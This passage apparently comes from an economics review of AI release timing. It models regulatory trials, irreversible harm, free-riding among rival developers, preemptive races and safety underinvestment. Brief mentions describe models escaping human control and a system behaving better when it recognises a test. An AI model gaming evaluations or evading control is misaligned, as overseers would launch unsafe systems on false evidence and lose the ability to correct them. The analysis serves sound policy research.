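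The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance for the expected damage, using its own estimate of the risk. This stops the developer from underestimating the bill, but the optimistic developer would still want a larger trial than the regulator does, because it thinks good results are more likely and so values the information more. To correct for this, the regulator would have to set the tax according to the developer's private beliefs, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic. A single rate for all developers would leave some trials too large and others too small.

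The policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or only a trial, and sets the maximum number of trial users. After seeing the results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. It needs no information about the developer's beliefs, because all developers in the model are at least as optimistic as the regulator and will therefore recruit as many users as it allows. (A tax that confiscated all revenue from an oversized trial would have the same effect.)

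If a developer is more cautious than the regulator, however, a maximum does not make it run the trial, so the policy corrects recklessness but not excessive caution. Developers sometimes choose restricted trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the kind of trial they mean.

### When a catastrophe cannot be undone

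"Reversible" can mean that the planner can withdraw a technology or that the planner can repair the harm it has done. Gans's case for earlier release requires only that the planner can withdraw the technology. The damage from the first period is permanent, and learning only prevents a second round of it, which helps little if the first round is a catastrophe. Gans's formula implies that the chance to learn raises the acceptable risk by at most a factor of 1 + δ, or two if δ is 1. Making the harm d a thousand times larger lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about a thousand, from 1.96% to 0.002%. A planner facing harm on that scale might still release a model partly to learn, but only if the model was almost certainly safe to begin with.

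Papers differ in what they mean by "irreversible". In Acemoglu and Lensman and in Gans, irreversible adoption leaves some existing users stuck with the technology, but the planner can still keep it from everyone else, so gradual release remains useful. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which second-period payoffs have no weight. Information then has no value, and the planner should release only what already looks worthwhile. Publishing a model's files comes close to this case, while running the model only on the developer's servers is closer to the first, where the planner can stop expansion.

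The argument for small trials also assumes that harm shrinks with the number of users. This is plausible for fraud or emotional dependence, but much less so if one user could make a biological weapon with the model's help, or if the model itself could escape human control. If an unsafe model would do its full damage even in a tiny trial, the expected loss in the example with the 5% risk is 5 for every person in the population. The expected gain from learning that the model is safe is at most 0.95 per person, so no trial is worth running. Screening users could lower the risk of misuse, but it would help less against a model that could escape control.

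In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a decision-maker can learn by waiting because time alone reveals whether a disaster is coming. But if only a deployed model can cause the disaster, a year without deployment gives no evidence about what would happen after release, so the decision-maker learns from waiting only if somebody uses the time for research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Each advance in capability adds to the danger, and so does each month in which a model is in use. Slowing down without learning anything therefore leaves the danger from each advance unchanged and adds months of exposure.

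Gan's laboratory does better by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then following its original development path. Because its computing power keeps growing, the same development later takes a smaller share, leaving more for safety. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8% under this plan, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to stay within fixed limits on monthly risk and delay. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Holding back a release also does not remove the danger that arises earlier, when a laboratory trains a model or uses it internally.

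A planner can also learn by studying a finished model without releasing it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone, so the planner can't learn from a first attempt. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can examine it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. When the planner can also run tests, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing is better than fixing a date in advance.

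This lets the planner learn without releasing the system or waiting idly, but it relies on tests that reflect the real danger. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. If the system behaved better whenever it recognised a test, the planner would launch too soon. Bostrom's pauses are also short partly because he considers only people alive today, many of whom would die of ordinary causes during a long delay. A planner who gave weight to future generations would have a reason to wait longer.

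How fast a planner would release also depends on its attitude to risk. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average outcome, and Gans's planner also maximises an expected value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would avoid transformative AI in nearly all the scenarios it considers, unless the technology was almost completely safe. Information from an early release would rarely justify the risk for such a planner.

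Even a planner who accepts the gamble should be wary of growing confident when nothing has gone wrong, particularly if harm takes time to appear. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer is learning or how fast. When harms are rare and extreme, each period without a disaster can make the developer just optimistic enough to continue, even though the regulator would stop if it held the same beliefs. A tax on each further step can then fail badly. They recommend a hard limit on how far the developer may go, which the regulator raises only when its own evidence improves. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), where developers learn both from use and from the passage of time, the rule with the best worst-case result is a cap on how fast the technology may expand, which the regulator adjusts over time.

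## Waiting for a rival to release first

A single decision-maker counts everything that a release reveals, but competing developers do not, because the first to release bears the loss if its model fails, while its rivals get the evidence without taking that risk. The strength of this reason to wait can be assessed on its own under the assumptions of the opening example: every developer has its own market, the models are either all safe or all unsafe, and a failure harms only the developer that caused it.

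### Risks that no developer takes

Suppose that there are N developers and that one of them, the pioneer, releases in the first period. The pioneer can expect (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL, exactly what a lone developer would get. Each of the other N − 1 developers waits, releases in the second period if the pioneer's model proved safe, and can expect (1 − λ)δ. Adding these up, the group gains from having a pioneer if

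(1 − λ)(1 + Nδ) − λL > 0, or λ < (1 + Nδ)/(1 + Nδ + L).

With L = 100 and δ = 1, the group's threshold is 2.91% for two developers and 9.9% for ten. The pioneer's threshold is 1.96% regardless of the number of rivals. Between the pioneer's threshold and the group's, nobody goes first, although the developers would gain as a group if somebody did.

The loss can be large. With ten developers and a 5% risk, the first to release expects to lose 3.10, while each of the other nine expects to gain 0.95. If each of the nine paid the first developer 0.35, all ten would come out ahead. Without such a deal, none of them releases its model.

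These thresholds use the joint-profit benchmark, so they do not show that the public would want the release. If the total value of a safe model to everyone is four times its developer's profit (S = 4), the social threshold for ten developers is above 1.96% only if a failure causes less than 2,200 in total harm, or 22 times the developer's own loss.

### Who goes first

At lower risks, going first is worthwhile, but waiting is better still. Take two developers and a risk of 1.5%. A developer that releases in the first period can expect 0.47. If it waits and its rival releases, it can expect 0.985. If both wait, they reach the second period knowing nothing new, and neither releases, because 1.5% is above the one-period threshold of 0.99%. Each developer therefore wants to go first only if the other does not. The same is true for any risk between 0.99% and 1.96%. (Below 0.99%, both release at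 once, since even a single period of sales justifies the risk.)

In one possible outcome, one developer releases first and the other waits. This gives the pair its highest combined gain, 1.455, but the example doesn't determine which developer releases first, which is the worse role. A developer could secure the better role by convincing its rival that it would wait whatever happened.

If the two cannot settle this, each may decide at random. In the equilibrium where both do so, each releases with the probability q that makes its rival indifferent between releasing and waiting. For N developers, the condition is

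(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL = [1 − (1 − q)^(N − 1)](1 − λ)δ.

The left side is the pioneer's gain, and the bracket is the probability that at least one rival releases. At a risk of 1.5%, each of two developers releases with a probability of 48%. There is a 27% chance that neither releases and a 23% chance that both do, which duplicates the risk. With ten developers, each releases with a probability of 7%, and the chance that nobody does rises to 49%. In both cases, the expected gain per developer is 0.47, the same as for a developer with no rivals. On average, the delays and duplicated risks cancel the value of the free evidence.

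If the developers had more periods in which to act, each could keep waiting in the hope that a rival would release first. Economists call this a war of attrition, and oil companies seem to have fought one in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studies tracts of seabed that the US government leased between 1954 and 1980. A company lost its lease if it didn't start drilling within five years. Drilling was expensive, and only about half of the explored tracts produced any revenue, so a neighbour's results were valuable.

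Companies drilled many tracts soon after the sale and fewer as time went on, until drilling rose sharply in the last months before the leases expired. Hendricks and Porter found much the same pattern in areas with ten or fewer tracts as in larger ones. If the companies had coordinated, they would have finished earlier in the small areas, where there was less to explore.

Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, estimated a model of drilling decisions in the North Sea from 1964 to 1990, in which companies observed a rival's result with a probability of 64%. In simulations, removing the incentive to free-ride brought exploration forward by about a year and a half and raised the industry's surplus by 52%. Oil drilling is a good setting for isolating this effect because drilling first does not let a company take the deposit under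 its neighbour's tract. However, the leases also limited how long companies could wait, and AI developers face no comparable deadline.

### When confidence builds gradually

In the two-period example, one release resolves all the uncertainty, but in Keller and Rady's model, players learn gradually. At every moment, each of N players divides its resources between a safe machine with a known running cost and a risky one that may break down. The risky machines are either all good or all bad. A bad one breaks down at random, at an average rate h. In the simplest version, a good one never breaks down, so a single breakdown proves that they are all bad. Every player sees what the others do and what happens to them.

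In the case of an AI developer, using the safe machine represents holding a model back, and the machine's running cost, s, represents the profit the developer gives up by doing so. Dividing resources between the machines represents releasing the model to only some users. The average cost of a breakdown is c, the discount rate is r, and the probability that the risky machines are bad is λ.

Suppose that all players use the risky machine until somebody has a breakdown and then switch to the safe one for good. If the machines are bad, the first breakdown arrives at the rate Nh. Each player is equally likely to be the one that suffers it, so the expected cost per player is

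λ × Nh/(r + Nh) × (c/N + s/r).

The middle factor discounts this cost because the breakdown lies in the future, and s/r is the cost of using the safe machine for ever after. A player that never tried the risky machine would pay s/r from the start. Comparing the two gives the efficient cut-off, the highest risk at which the players should experiment if they want to minimise their combined costs:

λ* = (r + Nh)s/[h(rc + Ns)].

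Setting c to 100 and the other three quantities to 1 gives cut-offs of 1.98% for a lone player, 2.94% for two and 10.0% for ten, almost the same as in the two-period example. The efficient plan is different. In the two-period example, the group does best with a single pioneer in this range, because several unsafe models released together would all fail and each would lose 100. In Keller and Rady's model, all the players should start at once. Everyone stops after the first breakdown, so having more players gives the answer sooner without multiplying the losses.

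When players act independently, each one weighs the full cost of its own experiment against only its own share of what the experiment reveals. Keller and Rady study equilibria in which players respond only to the current risk and not to who did what in the past. Exactly one of these is symmetric, meaning that all players behave alike. At high risks nobody experiments. At intermediate risks everyone uses the risky machine a little, and more as the risk falls. At low risks everyone uses it fully. With the numbers above, their formulas give these thresholds:

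| Highest risk at which | Two developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| All developers release fully in the symmetric equilibrium | 1.49% | 1.10% |
| A lone developer would release | 1.98% | 1.98% |
| Developers begin a partial release in the symmetric equilibrium | 2.48% | 2.95% |
| Full release by everyone maximises joint profit | 2.94% | 10.0% |

At a risk of 2%, for example, two developers would each release to about 27% of their users, although their joint profit would be highest if both released to everyone. If nothing went wrong, they would each expand the release, reaching 59% of users when the risk had fallen to 1.7%.

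Developers with rivals start releasing models at higher levels of risk than a lone developer would. This is because, as Bolton and Harris observed, a player may experiment today to get other players to experiment sooner. If an early release goes well, rivals become more confident and expand their own releases. If the models then turn out to be unsafe, one of those rivals may suffer the first failure instead of the pioneer. The two-period example lacks this effect because the pioneer's release leaves nothing for later releases to reveal.

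With more developers, this encouragement grows more slowly than the value of the evidence to the group. Going from two developers to ten raises the efficient cut-off from 2.94% to 10.0%, but it raises the risk at which anyone starts only from 2.48% to 2.95%. That risk would stay below 3.1% with any number of developers. Full release also comes later, because each developer has more rivals to learn from.

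Players can also take turns. In Keller and Rady's asymmetric equilibria for two players, both use the risky machine fully when the risk is low, and one uses it while the other waits when the risk is intermediate. With the same numbers, experimentation starts at a risk of 2.75%, which is closer to the efficient cut-off than in the symmetric equilibrium. But at risks just above 1.49%, the symmetric equilibrium is better on average.

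A player can do better by experimenting first than by waiting. Suppose one player experiments while the risk is high and the other takes over once the risk has fallen. While it waits, the second player gets evidence without bearing the risk, but that evidence only leads to its own turn at bearing it. In the most unequal equilibrium, the second player gains nothing while it waits, and the first player does better.

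With good news, such as an oil discovery, free-riding makes players give up experimenting too early. If one discovery settles the question, nobody continues past the point where a lone player would stop. With bad news, free-riding can instead keep players from starting. Once they start, they do more with each day that passes without a breakdown, and only a breakdown stops them. But if the initial risk is too high for anyone to start, nobody learns anything and the risk stays the same. Ten developers facing a 5% risk would wait forever, although releasing is efficient at any risk below 10.0%. Safety research or testing could end the wait by lowering the risk without a release.

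How much of this inefficiency remains also depends on how players can respond to each other. Hörner and colleagues let players punish anyone who stops contributing: the others stop experimenting too, which leaves the shirker no evidence to free-ride on. They prove that this threat can remove free-riding entirely in some good-news models, and conjecture that it would do so in Keller and Rady's model too. Among AI developers, the threat would work only if each company could see whether its rivals were doing their share.

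### When rivals see failures but not effort

Bonatti and Hörner change one assumption of this model so that everyone still sees breakdowns, but nobody sees how much the others are experimenting. A period without breakdowns may then mean that the machines are good, or that the other players haven't started experimenting yet.

Partial use of the risky machine is no longer part of any equilibrium. A player that tries the machine a little more than planned, and sees no breakdown, becomes more confident than its rivals know and wants to use it even more. Each player therefore uses only the safe machine until some date, then only the risky one until there is a breakdown. The players also cannot settle on fixed starting dates in the range of risks where free-riding matters. If one expects the other to start soon, it prefers to wait and learn, but if it expects a long wait, it prefers to start immediately.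 In the only symmetric equilibrium, each picks its starting date at random.

Suppose there are two developers, the risk is 1.8%, and the other numbers are as before, so an unsafe model in full use takes one period on average to fail. Bonatti and Hörner's formulas then imply that each developer has a 10% chance of releasing at once, a 35% chance of picking a date within the next period, and a 55% chance of waiting until almost exactly one period has passed. By then, a developer that has waited thinks the risk is only 1.49%, because its rival may have released a model early on that still hasn't failed. There is a 30% chance that both have waited, in which case both have become more confident although neither has produced any evidence.

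Encouragement also disappears. A pioneer cannot persuade its rivals that a quiet period means anything if they do not know that it has started, so nobody experiments at a higher risk than a lone developer would accept. Adding developers makes the delays longer, and even with more developers to experiment, learning at first becomes slower. Expected gains per developer, compared with never releasing, are as follows at a risk of 1.8%, in units of one period's profit:

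| | Two developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone, seeing nothing of the others | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Developers see one another's failures only | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Developers see failures and effort (symmetric equilibrium) | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Joint-profit benchmark | 0.39 | 0.82 |

When effort is hidden, adding a tenth developer does not increase what each developer gains. *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (2024) finds a related "saturation effect" among consumers deciding whether to adopt a new product. In some environments, more opportunities to learn from others slow adoption and learning without making consumers better off.

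Visible effort helps here because the only news that can arrive is bad. When a developer sees that a rival has released and nothing has gone wrong, it becomes more willing to release its own model. In a good-news model, where the news would be a success, seeing a rival try and find nothing would discourage the developer, and Bonatti and Hörner note that visibility then does harm.

An AI developer's effort is only partly visible to its rivals, who can see a release but not how many people use the model in ways that could expose a fault.

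Bonatti and Hörner consider two remedies. A neutral intermediary, such as a trade association, could privately advise each player when to start, which lowers costs somewhat by making the starting dates less scattered. The players could also set up group insurance, in which the others partly compensate a player that suffers a breakdown. Bonatti and Hörner report that this can restore the efficient outcome whether or not players see one another's effort. Like the payments to the pioneer in the example with ten developers, the insurance works because those who benefit from the evidence share the cost of producing it.

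### What the theory leaves out

These models assume that what is true of one machine is true of all. The gain from waiting falls quickly as AI models become less alike. If the correlation ρ is 0.5 instead of 1 in the two-period example with a 1.5% risk, the expected gain from waiting falls from 0.985 to 0.24, because a rival's safe release leaves half of that risk in place. Releasing immediately still brings 0.47, so both developers release immediately. With these numbers, developers free-ride only if ρ is above about 0.65. Developers therefore have more reason to wait for evidence about shared weaknesses than about faults specific to one company.

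The players are also identical, which makes it harder to settle who goes first than it may be in practice. Suppose one developer earns 3 per period from a safe model and the other earns 1. At a risk of 1.5%, the first releases at once whatever its rival does, and the second waits. Hendricks and Porter found some evidence of this in the Gulf of Mexico, where companies were less likely to delay if their holdings in an area were unequal. An AI industry with a clear leader may avoid a war of attrition, although the leader will still turn down risks that would be worth taking for the group.

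AI developers compete for the same users, so a company that waits may lose customers as well as time. In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described a strategy of building models three to six months behind the most advanced ones, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* (2025). The reason was cost, not safety, but a company waiting for safety reasons would also let others go first and use what they had learned. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models in the meantime, so it had less to lose by waiting. By June 2026 it was hurrying to build its own frontier models, according to Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*.

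Finally, waiting protects a developer only if a rival's failure leaves it unharmed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case where the first developer's failure would ruin everyone. A developer that waited would suffer the same catastrophe as the one that released, so it would have no reason to let its rival take the risk first.

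## Releasing early to beat a rival

A developer that waits may lose customers to a rival, which gives it a motive for preemption, or releasing earlier than it otherwise would to get ahead of the rival. The strength of this motive depends on how much of the market a developer can keep by being first.

### Where a first-mover advantage could come from

Let k be the share of the later market that a developer keeps if it released first and a rival joined afterwards. If k is one half, being first brings no lasting benefit. Choi and colleagues assume that k is higher, partly because of user data. A developer learns from prompts and corrections where its model fails, especially on unusual requests that are hard to foresee, and a better model attracts more users, who supply more data. Switching also becomes harder once an assistant has learned a person's habits or a company has built a model into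 its software. A developer with better models may also build the next one faster by using them for programming and research.

A developer can use its own models to help with research without releasing them, so it benefits from being the first to build a strong model even if it releases nothing. This makes help with research a weaker reason to release early. Release still contributes to research indirectly, by bringing in money for computing power. Choi and colleagues argue that the cost of the best models is rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers.

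In theory, the market tips towards monopoly if user data improves models quickly enough relative to how fast the data loses value, according to *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026). But Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that this effect is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when learning soon levels off. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that users are also tied to an assistant because they would lose years of shared history by leaving, but that a right to take this history to a competitor would weaken the tie.

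Business customers' behavior suggests that releasing early gives only a fairly weak advantage, and that a good model released a few weeks late can still find customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models. It found frequent turnover among the leading models and developers, and no single model that dominated every type of use. Fradkin (2025) had already found that new models gain users quickly, with adoption levelling off within weeks, and that apps commonly use several models at once.

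Some evidence also suggests that customers are loyal. Demirer and colleagues report that more firms now use several models, but most concentrate their use on one. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), older versions of open-weight models stay in use alongside newer ones, perhaps because customers have already tested their software with them. But the data are a snapshot, so they cannot show how long customers stay. All these studies concern software that calls a model automatically, where switching may take a programmer an afternoon. People who confide in a chatbot every day may be harder to win over.

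*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) cites research showing that first-mover advantages depend on how fast the technology and the market change. If each model is out of date within months, an early lead should be hard to keep. No study seems to have estimated k for AI models.

### A race with nothing to learn from release

Two changes to the opening example isolate the effect of preemption. First, two developers now share one market, worth a total of 1 per period if their models are safe. Second, testing is perfect, so a developer that holds its model back for one period learns for certain whether it is safe. A developer therefore learns nothing from release that it would not have learned by waiting. As before, the models are either both safe or both unsafe, L is 100 and δ is 1. If both developers release in the first period, each gets half the market and bears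 half of any loss.

An early release changes the developers' joint profit only in the first period. If the models are safe, the developers together earn 1 in the second period whether or not either of them released early. If the models are unsafe, neither developer sells anything in the second period. An early release therefore raises joint profit only if it would be profitable in the one-period opening example, where the threshold was 1/(1 + L), or 0.99%.

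A single developer deciding for itself does a different calculation. Suppose that its rival waits. If it waits too, they split the second-period market, and it can expect δ(1 − λ)/2. If it releases, it has the first period to itself and keeps the share k in the second, so it can expect (1 − λ)(1 + δk) − λL. Subtracting one from the other, release is better if

(1 − λ)[1 + δ(k − ½)] − λL > 0, or λ < [1 + δ(k − ½)]/[1 + δ(k − ½) + L].

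With k = 0.75, which is probably generous for business customers, the threshold is 1.25/101.25, or 1.23%. Between 0.99% and 1.23%, each developer wants to release early although the two of them would earn more by waiting. At a risk of 1.1%, for example, a developer's expected profits are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Developer releases early | 0.63 | 0.44 |

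Each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, and each gets 0.44 instead of the 0.49 it would get if both waited. A developer that releases alone accepts an expected first-period loss of 0.11 to gain 0.25 in later sales, all taken from its rival.

A developer that expects its rival to release will accept even more risk. It would bear only half of the first-period loss, and if it waited it would be left with a quarter of the later market. The condition becomes

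(1 − λ)[1 + 2δ(k − ½)] − λL > 0,

which gives a threshold of 1.5/101.5, or 1.48%. Between 1.23% and 1.48%, each developer releases if it expects the other to and waits if it expects the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. At a risk of 1.4%, both developers expect 0.49 if they wait and 0.29 if they race, so the mere belief that a race is coming can cost each of them two-fifths of its profit.

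These thresholds change as follows with the first-mover advantage and the weight of the future:

| k | δ | Early release raises joint profit | Developer releases even if its rival waits | Developer releases if its rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | below 0.99% | below 0.99% | below 0.99% |
| 0.6 | 1 | below 0.99% | below 1.09% | below 1.19% |
| 0.75 | 1 | below 0.99% | below 1.23% | below 1.48% |
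| 1 | 1 | below 0.99% | below 1.48% | below 1.96% |
| 0.75 | 4 | below 0.99% | below 1.96% | below 2.91% |
| 0.75 | 100 | below 0.99% | below 20.6% | below 33.8% |

When δ is 1, even a developer that could keep the whole market would accept only about one and a half times the efficient risk to get ahead of a waiting rival. The size of the future market matters much more. If developers expect the later market to be worth a hundred times the present one, they will accept a 20% risk for a head start. The joint-profit threshold stays at 0.99% because the developers as a group would get the later market anyway, one test later. Evidence that customers switch easily is therefore only partly reassuring, since a small advantage in a very large market can motivate a developer as much as a large advantage in a smaller one.

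Choi and colleagues also find that races become more likely as the developers' models become more alike. When the models are more alike, one being safe makes the other more likely to be safe, so the developers are more likely to compete in the later market. This effect is negligible at the risks in the main example, where the 1.23% threshold would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points if the two models' safety were unrelated.

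### Choosing the date

In the two-period example, a developer can beat its rival by at most one period. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, lets two developers choose any release date while their models steadily improve. A lone developer would wait until the percentage growth rate of its model's quality fell to the discount rate. With a rival, each developer has a reason to release just before the other, so the first release moves earlier until releasing first is worth no more than releasing second.

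In Qi's example, suppose that quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is the highest possible, and that the discount rate is 10%. A lone developer releases at time 2.40, when quality is 91% of its maximum. With two developers and k = 0.75, the first release comes at time 0.28, when quality is only 25%. Harm in the example is the square of the shortfall in quality, so this release does about 70 times as much harm as the lone developer's.

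This result is far more alarming than the increase from 0.99% to 1.23%, but it depends on an implausible assumption. Qi assumes that the developer that releases first keeps three-quarters of the market even if its model reaches only 25% of its possible quality and its rival's reaches 91%. The turnover that Demirer and colleagues found suggests that customers would switch more readily than this. If users left a bad early model for a good later one, a developer would gain much less by rushing.

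Qi concludes that developers always release earlier than is best for society, and divides the resulting loss into two parts. One part arises because developers ignore the harm they do to others, which even a monopolist would do. The other arises because competing developers try to release before their rivals. But Qi assumes that developers collect the full value that users get from their AI models. This removes a major reason why a developer might release too late, so Qi's model cannot be used to show that reasons for haste outweigh reasons for delay.

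### Spending less on safety

A developer can also save time by doing less safety work while it builds a model. Formal models of this choice go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is for a team if a rival wins, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

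Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning when it would otherwise have lost is worth s × e to the team. The cost is the extra risk, ε, times the 1/n chance that it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If e is only one half, it is zero for two teams and 60% for five. More teams make the race riskier here because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so a smaller chance that its own cuts to safety will matter. Knowledge of capabilities can add to the danger. With two teams and the same values of 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it is also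 67% if everyone knows everyone's.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the probability that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

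They also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well compete for the prize.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that gets it first, that every firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that the probability of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 from building AGI, so it would not build it. But if a rival is going to build AGI regardless, a firm that stays out expects −20, while a firm that joins and has an even chance of winning expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 20 = −16. Joining is better only if the firm's entry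 adds little to the danger. If its entry raised the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 24%, it would do better to stay out.

This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. They may want a rule that slows everyone down but see no point in slowing down alone. Leaders who think their own company is unusually careful might behave the same way, so this behaviour is weak evidence that AI companies have passed the critical number.

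Having more rivals can reduce a developer's incentive to take risks. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who loosen the restrictions on a technology to make it more powerful. The most reckless player alone determines the probability of a catastrophe, while each player's chance of winning depends on how its technology compares with everyone else's. When players start from equal positions, the effect of a small loosening on a player's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This equals 0.25 for two players and 0.09 for ten. With many players, a slightly stronger technology rarely decides who wins, so each player has less to gain by taking risks.

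Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case if the prize is fairly small. His equilibrium condition implies that two rivals are worse than three only if winning is worth less to a player than avoiding the catastrophe. If winning is worth ten times as much as avoiding the catastrophe, the pressure to take risks is higher with three players than with two. Merging AI companies could therefore lower the risk in one model and raise it in the other. Recklessness gives a player an earlier finish in one model and a stronger product in the other.

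### Developers that have fallen behind

The companies in these examples are equals, but a developer that is behind has different incentives from one that is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two rival states trying to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state's knowledge grows at random through three levels. In every period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A weaker version is less likely to cause a disaster but also less likely to give the state that advantage. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology works perfectly and is safe.

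The laggard's choice is easiest to see if it expects to lose for certain by waiting. Let a disaster cost it 1 and losing cost it e, which is less than 1. An immediate attempt causes a disaster with probability d and ends the race one way or the other with probability p. The laggard then expects −e if it waits and −d − (1 − p)e if it tries, so it tries if

ep > d.

Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, so p is one half. If e is 0.6, the laggard expects −0.5 from trying and −0.6 from waiting, so it tries. If e is 0.3, it expects −0.35 from trying and −0.3 from waiting, so it waits. In the full model, the laggard may also catch up, which gives it another reason to wait.

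A laggard therefore uses a technology before learning to make it safe if losing would be very bad for it and its crude version has a reasonable chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that draws level can perform as well more safely. Under these conditions, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. If losing would be less bad or the crude version is too weak, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and a close race is more dangerous.

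The leader may respond to a desperate laggard by taking more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster that harms both. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold in that case, because the reward for winning is enough to produce them.

In this model, safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example, with e at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful versions if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Research that lowered the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would raise the probability that the race ends in disaster, because both states would stop holding back. Once both are using their most powerful versions, further improvements make the race safer.

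Companies are usually milder rivals than states, and losing a market is rarely as bad for them as causing a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost is an exception. Bankruptcy also limits how much it can lose from a disaster, so the two outcomes are about equally bad for it (e is close to 1), and it would take gambles that a secure company would refuse. A struggling developer with a fairly capable model is therefore a greater worry than one that is hopelessly behind.

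### When a race brings forward a worthwhile release

In the shared-market example, competition causes no error by the joint-profit benchmark if the risk is below 0.99%, because developers acting together would also profit from releasing early. Competing developers may each release early to stop the other getting ahead, but they would have chosen the same date without competing.

Above 0.99%, the race moves the date forward at the developers' expense, and the public may still gain. Using S and D as before for the total benefit per period of a safe model and the total harm from a failure, an early release is good for everyone together if

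(1 − λ)S − λD > 0, or λ < S/(S + D).

Suppose that S is 4 and the risk is 1.1%. Without a race, the developers would wait for the test, but the race leads them to release early. If a failure does total harm of 200, the threshold is 1.96%, so the early release is worth making. The public gains an expected 1.76, although the developers lose 0.11 between them. If the harm is 1,000, the threshold is 0.40%, and the public loses an expected 7.04 from the same release. Whether the developers are reckless therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do, which can't be inferred from their early release.

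The risk from releasing early also depends on what the developer would have done with the extra time. In this example, one more period is valuable because the test would catch every unsafe model. If a developer has already finished its tests and would spend the delay on marketing, releasing earlier adds no risk. If testing is imperfect, release also produces evidence, and the reward for being first may lead a developer to run a worthwhile trial that it would otherwise have left to its rival.

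Faster development also doesn't always take resources away from safety. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Above the critical number of firms, this also raises the risk of doom, but below it the risk falls, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed.

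## When one failure harms every developer

In the separate-market example, a developer that waits loses nothing when its rival's model fails. In practice, a bad enough failure could hurt the whole industry, because governments might restrict similar models and customers might stop trusting them. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people tend to judge all AIs for the actions of one. It also cites research in which an AI's failure affected opinions of other AIs more than a person's failure affected opinions of other people. A rival's release may therefore do a waiting developer more harm than good.

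### When the harm outweighs the free evidence

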